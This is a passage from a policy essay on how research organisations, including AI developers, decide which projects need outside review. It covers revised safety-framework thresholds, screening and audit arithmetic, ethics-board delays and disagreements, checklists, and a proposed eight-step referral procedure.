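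In April 2026 Anthropic explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to overall AI capabilities, not to the productivity of its researchers. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes about ten times the research labour, so a threshold based on doubled productivity would have been far easier to cross. But version 3.0 had already referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which fits the clarified meaning better, so the change looks to me more like a correction than a weakening of the threshold.

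Companies also tighten their rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the abilities its safety framework tracks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A policy that never changed would also soon be out of date, so a revision alone is not evidence of bad faith.

The best check on a revised rule is to apply the old wording to the next model. If both versions produce the same result, the timing of the change hardly matters. If only the old rule would have required stronger safeguards or a review, the company should explain why that result was wrong. For example, in its entry for 26 May 2026, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the danger better, but doesn't say whether the change would have altered which models met the threshold. Companies could make this check routine by promising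 to assess the first model after any revision under both versions.

### Evasion, mistake or vague rule

These cases differ in how clearly they show intent. Nvidia's is the clearest, because the company designed a product to fit a published limit and said so. This was lawful, and the remedy was to change the rule.

The Zurich researchers also knowingly broke the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their statement that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules." This doesn't show that they meant to deceive their own committee. They may have believed that the group application covered the new methods. Only the application and their correspondence with the committee could show whether that belief was reasonable.

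EcoHealth's report was late, and investigators found no support for its excuse. It is much harder to establish whether EcoHealth knowingly withheld a reportable result, because the reporting condition was loosely worded and NIH had explained it poorly. The Facebook study looks more like a gap in the rules than a scheme, since nothing public shows that anyone divided the work to keep it away from Cornell's board. Coast, a reviewer, was careless, and the only people known to have tried to deceive it were government investigators. The public record doesn't show whether the companies' revised thresholds were retreats or corrections, and finding out would require the internal discussions that led to each change.

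A team that tells the reviewer in advance about a fact that might trigger review, and asks whether the rule applies, is unlikely to be evading it. Repeated mistakes in an organisation's favour can suggest evasion. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour or hinder its projects, ten in a row would all favour them only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). A shared misunderstanding could produce the same run, so the pattern justifies an audit but isn't enough to accuse the organisation of evasion.

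Intent should affect what happens to the people involved more than what happens to the project, which needs the same review whether someone hid it, misclassified it or followed a bad rule.

### How the capsid project could slip through

The capsid partners could stay below every trigger without meaning to. The company might run the sessions with the sixty volunteers and give the university only averages, so the university's ethics board would see no human subjects. It might then make the capsids in its own laboratory because it had a free bench, which would keep the work outside federal biology review. Engineers might adapt the model in several small runs, each too minor for anyone to report as a change.

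Each decision has an ordinary explanation, and no single reviewer would see them all. The partners could prevent this by keeping one description of the whole project, with the date of every change and the name of whoever decided that a trigger didn't apply. Every reviewer should get the full description, including the parts that others are supposed to check. If the partners moved a stage from the university to the company, the description should also record whether they already knew that it would need review.

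## How many projects to refer and how to check the rest

Even honest teams that keep full records will misclassify some projects. A trigger is a screening test, like a mammogram, and any organisation that sets one is choosing how many missed cases and needless referrals to accept, whether or not it calculates them.

### Screening a thousand projects

A hypothetical research organisation starts 1,000 projects a year, 20 of which need outside review. Its trigger catches 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980.

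| | Need outside review | Don't need it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referred | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not referred | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three quarters of the referred projects are harmless, although the trigger refers only one harmless project in twenty. Harmless projects are so common that even this small error rate produces more referrals than the real cases do. The trigger may therefore be working as intended even if reviewers clear most of the projects they receive.

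Suppose the organisation widens the trigger so that it catches 95 per cent of the projects that need review but flags 15 per cent of the rest. The organisation now misses only one project but makes 147 needless referrals. The wider trigger catches three more projects and adds 98 needless referrals, or about 33 for each extra project caught. The change is worthwhile if a missed case does more than 33 times as much harm as a needless referral. That is easy to believe of work on a dangerous virus but less so of a survey with a weak privacy plan, so one organisation may want a wider trigger for some fields than for others.

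### Auditing the other 935

The organisation can also look for missed cases by auditing the projects it didn't refer. The federal biology policy allows its reviewers to audit at most 25 per cent. If auditors read a random 25 per cent of the 935 files, each missed case has a 75 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all four are left out is about 32 per cent (0.75⁴), so the audit has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditors would have to read about 53 per cent of the files, or 493 projects.

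On average, the smaller audit finds one missed case and leaves three. Finding one is still useful because it may show which question people are answering wrongly, and the auditors can then search for similar projects. Finding none does not rule out many missed cases. Even if there were ten, a 25 per cent audit would overlook all of them about 6 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that auditors recognize every missed case they read. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 68 to 41 per cent, and even reading all 935 files would raise it only to 94 per cent. Auditors who rely on the original checklist, or on the investigator's own summary, may well repeat the original mistake. An organisation can measure how often its auditors recognize missed cases by adding a few invented ones to the audit and counting how many they catch.

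Auditors are more likely to find a missed case if they know which projects to focus on. Suppose 200 of the 935 projects have a warning sign, such as a test score just below the threshold or a stage that moved to a private laboratory. The table shows the chance of finding at least one missed case with three ways of choosing 234 files, again assuming that auditors recognize every missed case they read.

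| Files the auditors read | Three of the four missed cases have a warning sign | Missed cases are scattered at random | None has a warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 234 chosen at random | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| All 200 with a warning sign, 34 others | 100% | 68% | 17% |
| 117 with a warning sign, 117 others | 94% | 68% | 50% |

Concentrating audits on suspicious files works very well if the warning signs are good, but people who want to avoid review may learn what auditors look for. Splitting audits evenly between suspicious files and others works almost as well when the signs are good, and still has a fair chance of catching evasion when they are useless.

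### What a referral costs

Most of the evidence on delay comes from ethics boards. A report by Indiana University quotes 2022 medians from AAHRPP, which accredits research-protection programmes: 42 days from submission to approval by a full board, 18 days for expedited review and 10 for an exemption. Indiana's own median for full-board approval ranged from 14 to 39 days over three quarters. At the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, the *2024 Annual Dashboard Report* shows that expedited review took slightly longer than full-board review, with medians of 62 and 59 days. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* found a median of 35 days at 45 centres in lower- and middle-income countries, with an interquartile range of 17 to 66 days.

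People disagree about how much this delay matters. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, argues that slow ethics review leads to deaths, in reply to a critic who sees no data showing that boards delay trials. Pearce's best evidence is a "Real-Time IRB" project that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. This suggests that much of the wait was avoidable, though the faster reviews may have been less careful. Pearce also cites a median of 216 days to approval by a central board, but the count starts at a kickoff call, so it may include time the researchers spent preparing their application.

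Export licences take longer, averaging 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025 and 60 days in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023, and attributes the delays partly to the loss of roughly 20 per cent of Commerce's staff under the current leadership. Staff losses in 2025 can't explain most of that increase, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

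Averages also hide the worst cases. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 exporters in early 2026, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days, and respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. Industry associations distributed the survey, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. A fifth of respondents said they were restructuring their business to avoid items under certain ECCNs. That may be lawful, but it shows that people can respond to a slow referral by changing their work to avoid another, so needless referrals can lead to missed cases.

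There is little information on the review of borderline biological research beyond the new federal reviewers' 90-day target and the 2025 suspensions, which had lasted more than a year for some projects.

Reviewers can also run out of time. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that a committee in England meets once a month and considers about six studies in four hours, or 40 minutes each. At that pace, one committee would need 11 meetings, or nearly a year, to review the invented organisation's 65 referrals, and more than two years to review the 166 referrals from the wider trigger.

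### Different boards, same study

England's Health Research Authority sometimes sends one real application to many ethics committees to see how far they agree. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises and a third that a research team ran without telling the committees it was a test.

Six of 15 committees rejected a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and the other nine gave provisional opinions. Five of 20 rejected a study of sleep boxes for newborn babies. In the unannounced test, a trial involving premature babies, three of 12 committees rejected the plan and nine eventually approved it. On these counts, two committees chosen at random to review the same study would have reached different outcomes 39 to 51 per cent of the time.

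Their reasons varied even more. The 15 committees raised 130 different themes about the herbal trial, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. The committees in the two official exercises couldn't question the researchers, which may have made them harsher. Committees in the unannounced test could question them, and the three rejections came from committees that found opt-out consent ethically invalid, a disagreement of principle that better paperwork wouldn't settle.

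Much AI research uses only existing data, and experts disagree about the risks of such studies too. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* found "fundamental disagreements" among IRB experts on this point. One participant thought a conservative institution might see more than minimal risk in a database study that another institution would treat as routine.

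Boards seem more consistent when they only have to decide which kind of review a study needs. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked 313 approved protocols against the federal decision charts. Of the 140 that had gone to a full board, 97.8 per cent had been sent there in line with the charts. This is encouraging for written triggers, but a sample of approved protocols can't show how many studies never reached a board.

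Repeating a review can also be wasteful when the reviewers all agree. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals used a standard protocol and 13 of them had it reviewed independently. Every site got approval without revisions to the protocol or consent form. Relying on one board can avoid this duplication, but *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* warns that, for simple studies, setting up the arrangement may take more work than separate local reviews.

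The disagreement between boards complicates the screening arithmetic, which assumes that exactly 20 projects need review. If competent reviewers disagree about some of them, the number of missed cases depends partly on who does the audit. Two auditors should therefore read each doubtful file separately before anyone counts it as an error.

### Checklists and second opinions

Short yes-or-no checklists have the best evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes a pilot in which investigators at ten US universities used an online form to find out whether their studies were exempt from ethics review. The pilot ended in 2017 and included 542 cases, and investigators took less than 15 minutes on average. The form's answer matched the ethics board's for 81 per cent of the 264 studies it processed fully.

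The report on the pilot suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94 per cent without two kinds of disagreement. In at least 10 cases the university was stricter than the rules required, and in up to 23 the investigator misunderstood the exemption categories. It is fair to set aside the stricter decisions, but the misunderstandings should count against the form, because investigators have to use it. Reclassifying only the 10 stricter decisions as agreement gives about 85 per cent. None of these figures separates missed cases from needless referrals.

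The form's most important fault was letting through some studies that collected sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, along with data that could identify people. Its designers added questions about this and put the questions that rule out a study first. They also clarified the definitions of "research" and "human subjects", after investigators appeared to have trouble with them in 120 cases. An AI organisation should expect the same trouble with phrases such as "raises a listed ability".

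Other universities have put similar tools into regular use. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that submissions "dropped dramatically" after the University of Wisconsin-Madison let staff certify for themselves that quality-improvement projects weren't research on people. This is good evidence that needless referrals fell, but submissions would also fall if the tool wrongly cleared dangerous projects.

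A second person who classifies each project independently and has no stake in the answer could catch some of these mistakes. Suppose the invented organisation adds someone as accurate as its trigger, and refers a project if either flags it. If their errors are independent, the organisation will miss about one project instead of four and make about 96 needless referrals instead of 49. The wider trigger would miss as few projects but make about 50 more needless referrals. If the second person makes the same mistakes as the trigger, adding them doesn't help. HHS advises against letting investigators exempt their own studies, which supports having a second person classify projects, but it cites no trial of the idea.

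An AI model could do this job cheaply, and *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes a pilot with ChatGPT. Ready-made products need checking first. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* cites a preliminary review of 42 ChatGPT-based applications for ethics-board work, which found that only four had specific training for the task and only five could describe the basics of what a board does. Models have improved since, so an organisation would learn more by testing a current one on its own past cases, including known mistakes. An AI company that used its own model would also have to decide whether that model counts as a classifier without a stake.

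### Records, deadlines and published counts

The other tools have less evidence behind them. Auditors can check a recorded negative determination only if it includes the reasons. The ChatGPT pilot's introduction mentions that some Japanese review boards write comments as brief as "no issues", from which an auditor would learn almost nothing. NIH (2026) proposes compulsory templates for biosafety committees' minutes and incident reports. The same draft would let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, leaving the full committee more time for difficult ones. Nobody has yet tested whether these changes reduce errors.

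A decision not to send a project to review also needs an expiry condition. At UC Irvine, researchers can use an online tool to determine that their own study is exempt, and the result counts as official confirmation. They handle later changes themselves unless a change makes the study ineligible, in which case they must submit it. This saves the review office a lot of work but relies on researchers to notice when a change makes their study ineligible.

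A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. Export officials must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but more than half the exporters in CSIS's survey reported average waits twice that long. A bill before the U.S. Congress restates the limit in response to complaints about delays. Automatically approving overdue projects would give reviewers a strong reason to hurry, but would also let the most difficult cases through. It is safer to pass an overdue case to a named senior person who has to explain the delay.

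Published counts of approvals and delays let outsiders see whether a system is failing, but they don't reveal missed cases unless they include audit results. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require figures on export licences approved, denied and returned without action, with average and median times by country and ECCN. GAO has asked HHS for similar openness about its reviews of pathogen research.

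Letting staff refer projects themselves may catch cases the forms miss, since a technician may know that an experiment has changed before the project lead reports it. The best precedent is aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. No research organisation appears to have measured how many missed cases staff referrals would catch.

### Who has the data

A well-written trigger can still fail if whoever must act on it can't see that it has been met. Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents to international authorities on ten cases, some of them with altered details. Five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and three were set aside. The test was small, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently, but it showed this problem with triggers that require confirmed harm.

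If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the developer may see the conversation but not what the person does next. Police or doctors may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. A rule to report the conversation can therefore work, but a rule to report only once it has caused an injury depends on information the developer doesn't have. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado mention other cases, state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered through intelligence work and journalism. They recommend mapping who can observe what, and when, before deciding where to put a trigger.

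The same mapping would help the capsid project. The ethics board would see the plan for the sixty volunteers, the company's engineers would know when the model changed, and the laboratory would be the first to learn which capsids avoid antibodies. The partners could therefore tell the engineers to report every new model version, and the laboratory to report any capsid that passes a stated level in the antibody test. An instruction to seek review "if the designs prove dangerous" gives nobody a clear task.

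### A referral procedure for an AI research organisation

The deadlines and audit share below are starting points, which an organisation should adjust once it has its own figures.

1. Before work starts, the project lead describes the whole project, including partners, funding and models, and answers about ten yes-or-no questions. Those that lead straight to referral come first, and "don't know" counts as "yes". The university pilot supports a short form, and its 120 confused cases are a reason to treat uncertainty as a warning.
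2. Within five working days, someone outside the project's chain of management classifies it from the same description, without seeing the lead's answers. Either person can refer it. HHS's advice on conflicts of interest supports this step, but the expected gain comes from arithmetic rather than a trial.
3. If both decide against referral, they record their reasons, the model version and the facts that would change their answer. HHS recommends keeping the grounds for an exemption available for audit.
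4. A referred project goes to reviewers who don't answer to the organisation, with a 30-day deadline. If they miss it, a named executive must explain why and set a new date, and the work waits. The Real-Time IRB result suggests that 30 days is achievable, while the export survey shows that a deadline alone isn't enough.
5. The description names who will first see each important change or result, and that person must report it. This follows from the work of Gomez and colleagues.
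6. Any employee can send a project to the outside reviewers without a manager's permission. Aviation's no-blame investigations are a precedent, but the evidence for research is thin.
7. Every three months, outside auditors read 25 per cent of the new negative determinations, half chosen at random and half because of warning signs. The organisation adds a few invented files to test them, and two auditors read each doubtful case. The audit arithmetic supports the split, and the English committees' disagreements support the second reader.
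8. Once a year the organisation publishes how many projects it screened, referred, changed and stopped, the median and longest waits, and the number of missed cases that auditors found. GAO's criticism of HHS supports publication, though nobody has shown that it reduces errors.
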